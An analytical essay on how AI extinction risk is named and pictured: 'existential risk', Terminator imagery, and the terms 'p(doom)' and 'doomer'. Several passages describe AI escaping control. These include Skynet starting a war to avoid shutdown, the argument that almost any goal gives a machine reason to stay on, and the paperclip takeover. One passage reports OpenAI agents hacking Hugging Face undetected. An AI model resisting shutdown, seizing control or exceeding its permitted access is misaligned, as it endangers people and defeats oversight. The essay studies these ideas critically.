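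One reply is that a person can worry about extinction without holding any of these views. EA Forum's *History of existential risk* lists an October 2021 interview with the researcher Carl Shulman about "the common-sense case for existential risk work", two months before Cremer and Kemp's essay appeared. Such a case can rest on expected deaths among people alive today. A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches the compatible conclusion that it is worth paying to reduce the risk of AI doom even if the probability is low.

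As for the charge that the approach favours elites, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that even someone who cares about humanity's cosmic future should want AI development to go slowly. Technological utopians say that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, but it could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct.

A defender could also say that "potential" is deliberately vague, and that people can supply their own idea of a good future. But then people will disagree about which outcomes are existential disasters, and somebody still has to decide which ones to spend money on preventing.

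The common-sense reply is the strongest, but it defends only the part of the definition about extinction. Cremer and Kemp mainly criticized the clause about potential, and the CAIS statement avoided that criticism by leaving the clause out.

### A slower route to the same disaster

Kasirzadeh keeps the term "existential risk" but tries to widen it. She observes that most discussion of existential risk from AI imagines a sudden event, usually involving a superintelligence. As an example she quotes Ord, who understood a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". She calls this the decisive hypothesis, and adds an accumulative hypothesis that AI could lead to the same end more slowly.

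On the accumulative hypothesis, AI systems spread false information, manipulate people, leak personal data, discriminate, displace workers and help governments watch their citizens. None of these harms would end civilisation alone, but they reinforce one another and together wear down democratic institutions, markets and social trust. Eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off an irreversible collapse.

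Her proposal adds causes that could lead to the same outcome. If it is right, researchers who study disinformation and those who study superintelligence may be working on the same problem, which could ease the dispute between the two camps over attention and funding.

Slow disasters were already part of the subject, however. Bostrom's "whimpers" could take a very long time, and he warned that choices made soon might commit humanity to one. The focus on a sudden takeover therefore comes more from later writing about AI than from the founding definition.

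The weak point of the accumulative hypothesis is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from financial crashes, propaganda and dictatorship, so its supporters have to explain why AI would make the next collapse irreversible. Kasirzadeh suggests how people might set critical thresholds for social risks, but leaves the values to other work. Some researchers may also object that the hypothesis gives a wrongful arrest existential importance only as a small step towards the fall of civilisation, when the arrest is an injustice even if it never contributes to that.

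### What 81 papers took for granted

Bareis and colleagues examined what academic authors assume when they write about AI as an existential risk. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for AI paired with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", and for "rogue AI" and variants of "uncontrollable AI". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and cut the remaining 188 to 110 by reading the abstracts. At least two of the three researchers then read each article using a coding sheet. They rejected another 29, which left 81.

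Many of the 81 papers define AI by comparing it with humans, as a competitor that will overtake them. Many also mention consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and the reviewers complain that authors tend to assume machines will acquire these without showing how. Probability calculations are common, and their results vary widely. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another suggests that progress in AI agents built on language models could lower the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 percent.

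Almost none of the papers discusses the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which any future AI would depend. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that every way of improving AI eventually runs into resource constraints and the laws of physics. Bostrom's definition may have made it easier to leave these subjects out. It specifies an outcome but not how it comes about, so an author can describe a disaster that fits the definition without explaining how the AI would be built and paid for.

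In their review, Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many" or "some" instead of giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether a given assumption appears in 20 papers or 60. Searching for "rogue AI" also makes the sample more likely to include papers about AI going rogue. The reviewers acknowledge that their databases do not cover every view in the field, and that much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. They are also participants in the debate who want to move attention from extreme scenarios to the present. Their search took place almost two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without alerting anyone. That incident was far less severe than extinction, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as pure speculation.

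Bareis and colleagues also claim in their introduction that the narrative of catastrophic AI is "creating political lock-in effects". They point to von der Leyen's speech and to the October 2024 appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite a Californian AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump.

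This is evidence that the idea reached powerful people. To show lock-in, they would also need evidence that officials now want to discuss AI in other terms but find it too hard to switch. SB 1047 is a poor example because the governor vetoed it. They also include Marc Andreessen among those whose ties to Vice President JD Vance, they say, helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking, yet they describe him as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI development to go faster.

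### The four tests

"Existential risk" passes the first test for lock-in because rival terms existed early. John Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*, which Bostrom cited, had "human extinction" in its subtitle, and "global catastrophe" was also available by 2000. Neither phrase means quite the same as Bostrom's term, but either could have become the usual name for the subject.

It is unclear whether people came to prefer "existential risk" to Leslie's phrase by chance or on merit. In favour of merit, Bostrom's term covers permanent losses short of extinction, for which there was no established name. But many later users mean only extinction, for which Leslie's phrase is plainer, so precision can't be why they prefer "existential risk". They may like its academic sound or the abbreviation "x-risk", or they may have met it first. Even specialists use more than one term. The 2024 book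 containing later versions of the essays by Cremer and Kemp and by Beard and Torres is called *An Anthology of Global Risk*, though both chapters are about "Existential Risk Studies". No single term seems to have replaced the others; several remain in use, like the colours in an ordinary Pólya urn.

There is better evidence that people kept using the term because others already did. A research field and a Cambridge centre have it in their names. Cremer and Kemp kept it in their subtitle even though they objected to the definition, presumably because the readers they wanted knew the subject by that name. Kasirzadeh is unusually open about this kind of pressure. She writes about "humanity" rather than Earth-originating intelligent life, partly because most of the literature and public discussion already does, and because it fits the missions of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. She was choosing a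 definition rather than a name, but she had the same reason to follow earlier writers.

The term fails the fourth test, at least in politics, because officials did not have to be persuaded to give up "existential risk" before they would use alternatives. CAIS wrote "extinction" instead, and within four months the president of the European Commission was using CAIS's wording. Bareis and colleagues quote a description of SB 1047 that refers to "catastrophic harms". The term is more secure within the research field, but few have seriously tried to replace it there, since its main critics have mostly disputed the definition. The threshold has changed least. In Bostrom, Ord, the CAIS statement and Kasirzadeh, the gravest category is limited to harm from which humanity never recovers.

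## Terminator pictures: an image the advocates did not choose

Bostrom chose the words "existential risk", but the best-known picture of AI danger, a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes, came from Hollywood. James Cameron's film *The Terminator* came out in 1984, seventeen years before Bostrom first presented his definition. In the film, a military computer network called Skynet has turned on humanity. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays the robot assassin that Skynet sends back from 2029 to kill the mother of the future leader of the human resistance.

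James Cameron's *The Terminator* gave an old plot a face that people recognise at a glance. The Royal Society's December 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces the idea of intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*. Machines had already destroyed their masters in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot".

### From film still to stock picture

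Editors need pictures for stories about AI, but there is little to photograph. Software has no appearance, and a data centre looks like a warehouse. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson suggested showing the cubicles of the people who develop the systems. Such a picture would be accurate, but it would attract few readers.

According to the Royal Society, news organisations that are short of advertising income tend to pick familiar, sensational images from a stock set they can use quickly. The Terminator fits that description, and the society's report calls it the "image of choice" for many British news outlets in discussions of AI safety. That judgment comes from four workshops with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others, not from a count of published images. The report lists a study of recurring press images among the research still needed.

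The film stayed familiar partly because studios like to finance films that resemble past successes. By 2019 they had made six Terminator films. Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction* cites a poll from that year in which the Terminator and R2-D2, the friendly droid from *Star Wars*, were the best-known AIs in Germany.

When famous scientists began to warn about AI, newspapers used films to introduce the subject. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and two others wrote one such warning for the *Independent*. The headline began with the title of a new film, *Transcendence*. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) listed loss of control among the public's possible worries about AI and gave "Skynet" and the film *Ex Machina* as examples, evidently expecting readers to know what they meant.

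Researchers then had to argue against the picture. Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, thinks that superintelligent machines could be disastrous for humanity. But when his book *Human Compatible* was new, he told Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for the *Times* of London, that he refuses interviews until journalists agree not to use a picture of the Terminator. The newspaper had recently printed one beside its review of the book.

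Objecting to the picture can also keep it in circulation. The BBC article, published the week the sixth film came out, reported researchers' complaints that such films mislead people, but it also carried photographs from the series. The reporter ended by asking whether readers would have clicked on the story without a killer robot.

Researchers disliked the films for different reasons. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, told the BBC that uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". Russell complained that the films misrepresented a danger he took seriously. Yoshua Bengio said at the time that superintelligent AI was very far off, and later became prominent in AI safety. So an expert who rejects the picture may think the danger is imaginary, or may worry that people will dismiss a real danger because of the picture.

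### Malice, bodies and consciousness

Russell argues that an AI could harm people without hating them, although the skeleton's grin suggests hatred. In one of his examples, someone asks a very capable AI to cure cancer. It reads the medical literature within hours and comes up with millions of untested compounds. It then gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The machine does what it was told, and the fault lies in the instruction, which left out nearly everything else people care about. The NZ Herald reports that Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his family.

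The films are closer to this argument than the photographs are. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the operators of Skynet, a computer network, panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. AI safety researchers worry about something similar, since a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. The photographs that editors print show the robot instead of the network.

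AI also doesn't need a humanoid body to do harm. Bengio told the BBC in 2019 that the best AI systems couldn't have controlled a mouse's body. That was a fair reply to the film, but it hardly affected Russell's argument. Russell's example of damage that AI had already done was social media, where algorithms designed to maximise revenue promote inflammatory posts and gradually change what people want. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 didn't have bodies either. A robot soldier is a poor guide even to how armies use AI. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, mentioned the defence company Palantir's claim that its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine.

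People probably keep imagining AI with a body because they take humans as the model of an intelligent being, and because films need actors. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also cite the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's explanation that humanlike pictures of non-human things are easy to remember and pass on because they let people explain an unfamiliar system through beliefs and desires like their own.

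In science fiction, machines often become conscious before they rebel. Russell considers consciousness a distraction, because the danger comes from competence. He told Fortson that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back because he would have no idea where to start.

The Terminator picture gets loss of control right. At the Royal Society's first workshop, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles showing that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Loss of control is also central to the serious argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. Their example of a pessimist is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues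 that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a system that modifies itself, and that an existential disaster allows no second chance. Some of the premises they list for him involve malevolent actors whom the AI might encounter, but none is that the AI itself is malevolent.

The Terminator films also do not match Yampolskiy's point about second chances, because people in them lose control and then fight back, sometimes successfully. A picture of a robot with a gun suggests an enemy that soldiers could shoot.

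### Paperclips, gorillas and a monster in a mask

Advocates also offered other images. In 2003 Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips, so it turned first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. This paperclip maximiser has no malice and does not need a humanoid body or consciousness. The goal is deliberately trivial, to show that a machine could be extremely good at achieving its aims even if those aims are not sensible.

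The example is also easy to laugh at because paperclips are trivial. People ask why a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be stupid enough to want them. That question assumes that an intelligent machine would have sensible goals, which is the assumption Bostrom was trying to dislodge. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the idea into *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. Players understood the logic well enough to spend hours carrying it out, but a game about paperclips may not have frightened many of them.

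By 2023 the paperclip example had appeared in the tabloids. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, analysed a *Daily Mail* article that used it to show how an AI might reason its way to harming people. The same article asked whether humans were "creating a monster that will enslave rather than serve us", although the example was designed to explain the risk without a monster.

Russell prefers to talk about gorillas, whose future depends on what humans allow. He doesn't want humans to be in the same position with superintelligent machines. The comparison conveys the loss of control without suggesting hatred, since people endangered gorillas mostly while pursuing other aims. Its drawback as an illustration is that a photograph of a gorilla beside an article about computers would puzzle anyone who hadn't read the article.

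Russell has also supplied a more frightening image. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and politicians. Fortson found this a little ironic because Russell bans Terminator pictures. The film is about weapons that people deliberately use on other people, so it doesn't contradict Russell's complaint. Still, picture editors probably couldn't be expected to keep the two subjects apart.

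The shoggoth came from AI researchers and their followers on Twitter, who began sharing it in late 2022. Shoggoths are huge, shapeless, many-eyed creatures in the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. In the drawings, a shoggoth wears a small smiley-face mask. The creature stands for a language model trained on an enormous quantity of text, and the mask stands for the further training that makes it polite. The joke is that a chatbot's friendly manner reveals little about what is going on underneath. Freire and colleagues make a similar point, proposing the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language, as people see faces in clouds.

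Insiders enjoyed the shoggoth, but outsiders need to know something about both Lovecraft and how language models are trained to get the joke. Without that background, they see a picture of a monster, which again suggests that AI is malicious. Lovecraft's shoggoths were also servants that rebelled against their makers, so the drawing alludes to much the same plot as *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator*.

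### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz found that *New York Times* coverage of AI was more often optimistic than pessimistic, which one might not expect if the Terminator had dominated people's ideas about AI. They searched more than three million articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for its optimism about AI and marked the hopes and fears it mentioned. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one.

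As a share of articles about AI, expressions of fear of losing control more than tripled from their level in the 1980s. But this increase is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or about eight a year. A paragraph was counted as expressing a fear if even one worker said it did. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different worry, military uses of AI, it was right about 81 percent of the time. A separate test on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar trend in loss-of-control fears.

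*The Terminator* came out in the 1980s, when this fear was much rarer in the newspaper than it later became. Coverage of AI rose sharply in late 2009, after advances in deep learning and a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists to discuss its long-term dangers. The film may have given people a way to describe their fear, but something else seems to have made the subject newsworthy. Fast and Horvitz studied text, so their results can't show how often a picture of the Terminator appeared above an article.

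*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage and more negative sentiment after the release of ChatGPT. Horváthová cites another study, in which Roe and Perkins put 248 British headlines from early 2023, or 37 percent of their sample, in a category called "impending danger".

Her own collection contained 196 British newspaper articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release. Most mentioned the existential threat only in passing. She examined five closely. She says openly that she opposes the focus on distant, apocalyptic outcomes. One of the five, an opinion piece in the *Guardian*, used *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* as good and bad examples of how to think about AI, and dismissed discussion of extinction as "silly". Writers can therefore use familiar films to dismiss the danger as well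 as to spread alarm.

### Do killer robots change anyone's mind?

People had argued about the film's influence for years in the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), was "continually struck" by how much the Terminator films influenced that debate. He wondered whether people would fear such weapons if Cameron had never made the films. *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, had already argued that critics overstated this influence. It pointed out that American science fiction also contains plenty of benign killer robots, and that nobody seemed to think of those when worrying about real weapons.

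Two political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, tested the idea in a survey experiment that they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and which popular films and television series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that science fiction would be on their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether people objected more when the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

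Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened this tendency, but only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

This is good evidence that a brief reminder of killer robots doesn't change most people's views by much. But with about 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of a few percentage points. It also couldn't detect a lifelong effect of the films, because nearly everyone in both halves had presumably known about the Terminator for years. The devoted viewers may have learned their distrust from the films, or they may like such films because they already distrust machines.

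Watching a whole film can affect people more than being reminded of one. In an experiment by Appel and co-authors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role afterwards had a clearer understanding of humanoids than those who watched a control film. This suggests that films help people make sense of an unfamiliar technology, but it doesn't show that films make people afraid of it.

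Journalists may be more susceptible than their readers. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban didn't change when she called the campaign by its official name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". But she thought the name seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign.

### Who could have changed the picture?

Other images of dangerous AI existed before the Terminator, so editors had a choice. The best known was HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which speaks in a calm voice, appears on screen as a red light, and murders its crew. Horváthová recounts that the writer Arthur C. Clarke created HAL with help from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. HAL illustrates Russell's argument better than the Terminator does because it has no humanoid body and shows no obvious hatred.

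It is harder to attribute the Terminator's success to chance. A different favourite was clearly possible, since the Royal Society reports that the figure most often used to represent intelligent machines in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. But Doraemon represents AI in general, and an editor would be unlikely to choose him for a story about danger. The Terminator suits such a story because it is frightening even in a tiny picture, whereas HAL looks like a camera lens.

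The use of the Terminator image led to further use, through the film's sequels, stock photographs, and articles that reprinted the image to complain about it. Informed people tried to change the image and mostly failed.

Yet this is an odd sort of lock-in, because a newspaper can replace a photograph in a minute without rewriting a law or retraining anybody. Terminator pictures persist because the editors who choose them want readers to click, and the people who dislike the pictures have no part in that choice.

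It is unfair to blame the early advocates for the Terminator image, which predated their warnings and which many of them disliked. The BBC found that news outlets had also used Terminator stills to illustrate fairly minor technical advances that involved no warning of extinction. Milder language from the advocates might therefore not have kept the robot out of the newspapers, even if warning about machines wiping out humanity invited the comparison.

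## "Doom" and "doomer": from insiders' shorthand to opponents' label

The term "doom" came from people who argued about AI risk online. Many were rationalists, members of a community around LessWrong who try to reason more accurately and like to attach probabilities to their beliefs. Mathematicians write the probability of an event X as p(X), so p(doom) was an obvious and slightly comic abbreviation for the probability of doom.

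Tim Tyler, the programmer who probably coined "p(doom)" in 2009, used it again on LessWrong in 2010 while arguing that the organisation now called MIRI had a financial motive to exaggerate the danger. He advised against consulting a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted people's dollars. Using "doom" to belittle people who worry about AI is therefore almost as old as the term "p(doom)".

The expression seems to have been rare in print until late 2021. LessWrong users then became more pessimistic. According to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, several events in April 2022 made many people sharply more pessimistic. The post was meant to help readers cope if they expected to lose everyone they valued "in the next decade or two".

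Yudkowsky disliked p(doom), though some insiders assumed he had invented it. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, only for them to trade p(doom) instead. He thought the number worked as "some sort of weird astrological sign". One commenter blamed Yudkowsky because he had written in April 2022 about humanity's remote odds of survival. He replied that he had written about changing the odds and had never given an absolute number.

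After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the habit spread to people who had never read LessWrong. Yoshua Bengio gave an interviewer a figure of about 20 percent that July, and Schumer put the question to his Senate forum in December. The expression was short, which helped it spread. A commenter on the post about Yudkowsky's complaint noted that p(doom) can get through "tweets and shouted conversations in bay area house parties". Yudkowsky wanted people to ask one another what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, a longer question that is harder to pass on in those settings. Other commenters asked whose policy he meant and why there had to be only one.

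### One word for many probabilities

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom). "Doom" may refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. According to King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, some people use p(doom) to mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five or ten years, while others allow a century or two. Still others mean the chance of death if somebody builds superintelligence.

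One person can give different figures for different bad outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 percent. That figure is one of several guesses he published in April 2023, a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans would die in those ten years at 20 percent, so a reader who takes "50 percent" as his estimate of mass death more than doubles it.

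The same list puts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, at about 50 percent. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he lowered his estimate to between 10 and 20 percent after taking other people's opinions into account.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Ruth and Peter agree about everything. They think there is a 25 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2036, and an 80 percent chance by 2100. If somebody does, they see an even chance that governments and companies take effective precautions. They put the chance that AI permanently takes control at 10 percent with precautions and 70 percent without them. The overall chance of a takeover, given superintelligence, is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 40 percent. They think half of all takeovers would kill everybody, and that any takeover would come soon after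 superintelligence was built.

| What "doom" might mean | Calculation | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2036 | 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 5% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 16% |
| AI takes control by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.4 | 32% |
| AI takes control, if somebody builds superintelligence | 0.4 | 40% |
| AI takes control, if somebody builds it without effective precautions | 0.7 | 70% |

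If Ruth has the first meaning in mind and Peter the last, she says 5 percent and he says 70. A journalist who printed both numbers would make Peter look far more worried than Ruth, although they would give the same answer to any properly worded question.

The last row covers the condition Yudkowsky cared about most. His first objection to p(doom) was that people should say what they expect given a particular course of action. A campaigner may say 70 percent to warn what will happen if nobody acts, while a forecaster may say 40 percent because she expects some people to heed the warning.

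People can also give the same probability of doom while disagreeing about what doom would be. In *Taboo P(doom)*, two people report the same figure, but one expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms, while the other expects a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and people may even live well. They would probably want to spend money on different things.

Surveys avoid some of this by using fixed wording. One 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A version limited to the next hundred years had the same median and a mean of 14.4 percent, so the time limit hardly mattered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a nearly identical question to the audience at a Harvard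 event, and the median answer was about 50 percent. The new question added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which might have raised the answers a little. But most of the tenfold gap probably comes from the kind of people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction.

Much of the disagreement is therefore real. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were the least worried. He thinks their unfamiliarity influences their estimates. The reverse is also possible, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

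There is a case for keeping p(doom) as a crude way to sort people by their views, though used like this it tells us rather little about the risk. *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends asking an AI company employee for the number to decide what to talk about next. On this view, someone below 1 percent probably hasn't heard the arguments, whereas someone at 80 percent needs to discuss what to do. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90 percent and Ball's was below 0.1 percent, a gap that no definition would close.

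### From a probability to a type of person

King wrote in January 2024 that members of one subculture had begun to use a high p(doom) to show that they belonged, and that the term had become an easy target for everyone else. Opponents had responded with "doomer", which let them treat a varied collection of people as one group and dismiss them all as soon as one made a bad argument.

Opponents took the word "doomer" from existing online slang, where it meant someone who expected civilisation to collapse because of peak oil, overpopulation or climate change. The word suggests a gloomy temperament, which is easier to mock than an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

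A few people accept the label. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show called *Doom Debates*, appeared as the "AI Doomer" in the title of a 2025 episode. But Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has spent time among AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard anyone in the field call themselves a doomer. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the same reporters that effective accelerationists were among the word's main users. He called it a "group signifier" because it identifies the speaker as an accelerationist and the target as an opponent.

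Kaplan's fieldwork comes closest to a study of who uses the label. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of showing readers the same argument with and without the word "doomer" attached to its author.

Kaplan also described a version of accelerationism in which building AI quickly would be good even if it wiped out humanity, because intelligence would still advance. Someone who believed that could have a very high p(doom) without anyone calling them a doomer. In practice, the word seems to refer to people who want to slow down or regulate AI because of the danger, whatever their p(doom).

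The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made the case against such people in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". According to Texas Public Radio, he argued that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, and that fears of existential risk were overblown. He could answer economists who study unemployment and philosophers who study extinction in one essay, though they have little in common, because both were obstacles to building faster.

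### Coxon, the "doomers" and the "boosters"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

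Coxon's best-known lines contain no percentage and no jargon. In 2024 King had advised people to drop p(doom) in front of a general audience and say things like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". Coxon may not have read King, since the phrase is common, but the posts were a fair test of King's advice. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put their views at 169 million within five days, 28 times as many as for the researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, so the count doesn't measure how many people Coxon persuaded.

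The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Accounts differ on the period this figure covers, with paddo giving "this decade", which ends around 2030, and others giving the next decade, which would end in 2036.

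Coxon spoke plainly, but within days The Information labelled him a doomsayer in the headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. A week after his resignation, Euronews' guide *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) introduced the dispute as a clash between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense. By that division, Coxon and Amodei are presumably both doomers, even though Coxon had just resigned from Amodei's company in protest.

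Amodei did say he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agree about the danger, but Amodei intends to keep building, while Coxon thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Hostile writers defended this grouping openly. A commentary in The Dossier described two camps of "AI Doomers": effective altruists who would like to halt AI altogether, and companies such as Anthropic, which supposedly use the danger to promote a share sale. It conceded that most of them were sincere, but said they all believed "the right people" should be in charge. In this usage, "doomer" had come to mean someone who wanted control rather than someone who expected doom.

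The serious argument here is that strict licensing could entrench a few large companies, and that people who want a halt and people who want supervised development might both end up supporting such licensing. But a writer could make that argument without the word "doomer", and would then have to explain why someone who wants Anthropic to stop building is Anthropic's ally.

The coalition for restrictions was even more mixed than the commentary suggested. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon appeared at the same conference in Washington, according to Texas Public Radio. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI.

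### Does talk of doom lead to violence?

Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the language of doom can do worse than put people off, because people who think the end is near will tolerate more risk and may support extreme acts to prevent it. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, and Abrams says he carried a manifesto with a list of AI leaders to kill. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like offshoot of the rationalist community linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence. She adds that this leader did not represent rationalists.

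These cases make the link plausible, but we can't tell from them how strong it is. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of those tens of millions of adults attack anyone, so believing that the end is near must be a poor predictor of violence. Her older example, the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski, bombed people for nearly twenty years over industrial society in general, well before chief executives talked about extinction.

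Coxon's complaint was almost the reverse of hers. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and then express fear in private. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had similarly argued that when researchers state only the low end of their range, because it is easier to defend and alarming enough, readers anchor on a figure the researchers don't believe.

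Abrams also wants companies to be open about the risks, so she and Coxon disagree less than it first appears. She wants warnings to be factual and calm. That would rule out some lines she quotes from a documentary trailer, such as the remark about people who don't expect their children to reach high school. It would still allow "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone", which is frightening but calmly worded. The suspect's reported statement to the podcast was fairly calm too. *On AI Doom* observes that his beliefs weren't far from those of many leading voices in the field. If those beliefs moved him to act, milder wording would have made little difference, and only concealment would have kept them from him.

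People who expect a catastrophe should therefore say so, and specify what they expect to happen, when, and under what conditions. They can also say every time, without being any less candid, that violence is wrong and would not stop anyone from building AI.

### Who could retire these words?

The terms p(doom) and "doomer" have different results on the four tests for lock-in, mainly because people use p(doom) to describe their own beliefs and "doomer" to describe someone else.

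Both "p(doom)" and "doomer" had early alternatives. In 2021, before p(doom) caught on, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, using two questions about how much of the future's value humanity might lose. People could already be called "alarmists" or "doomsayers". The success of the newer terms doesn't seem to have been luck. P(doom) was less precise than Bensinger's questions but far easier to repeat, and "doomer" was a ready-made insult.

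People's use of p(doom) encouraged others to use it, since an estimate is more interesting when it can be compared with other people's. Campaigners and reporters began to keep lists of these estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)*, an academic paper, took its experts' figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

Informed users including Yudkowsky, King and the researcher Neel Nanda have tried to get rid of p(doom), but people still use it. Nanda declines to give a number because being asked for one implies that it matters more than it does. Other informed users like the term, or would simply replace it with the probability of an AI takeover, and anyone who wants to stop using it can do so without losing anything, as Coxon showed. The term is therefore at most weakly locked in.

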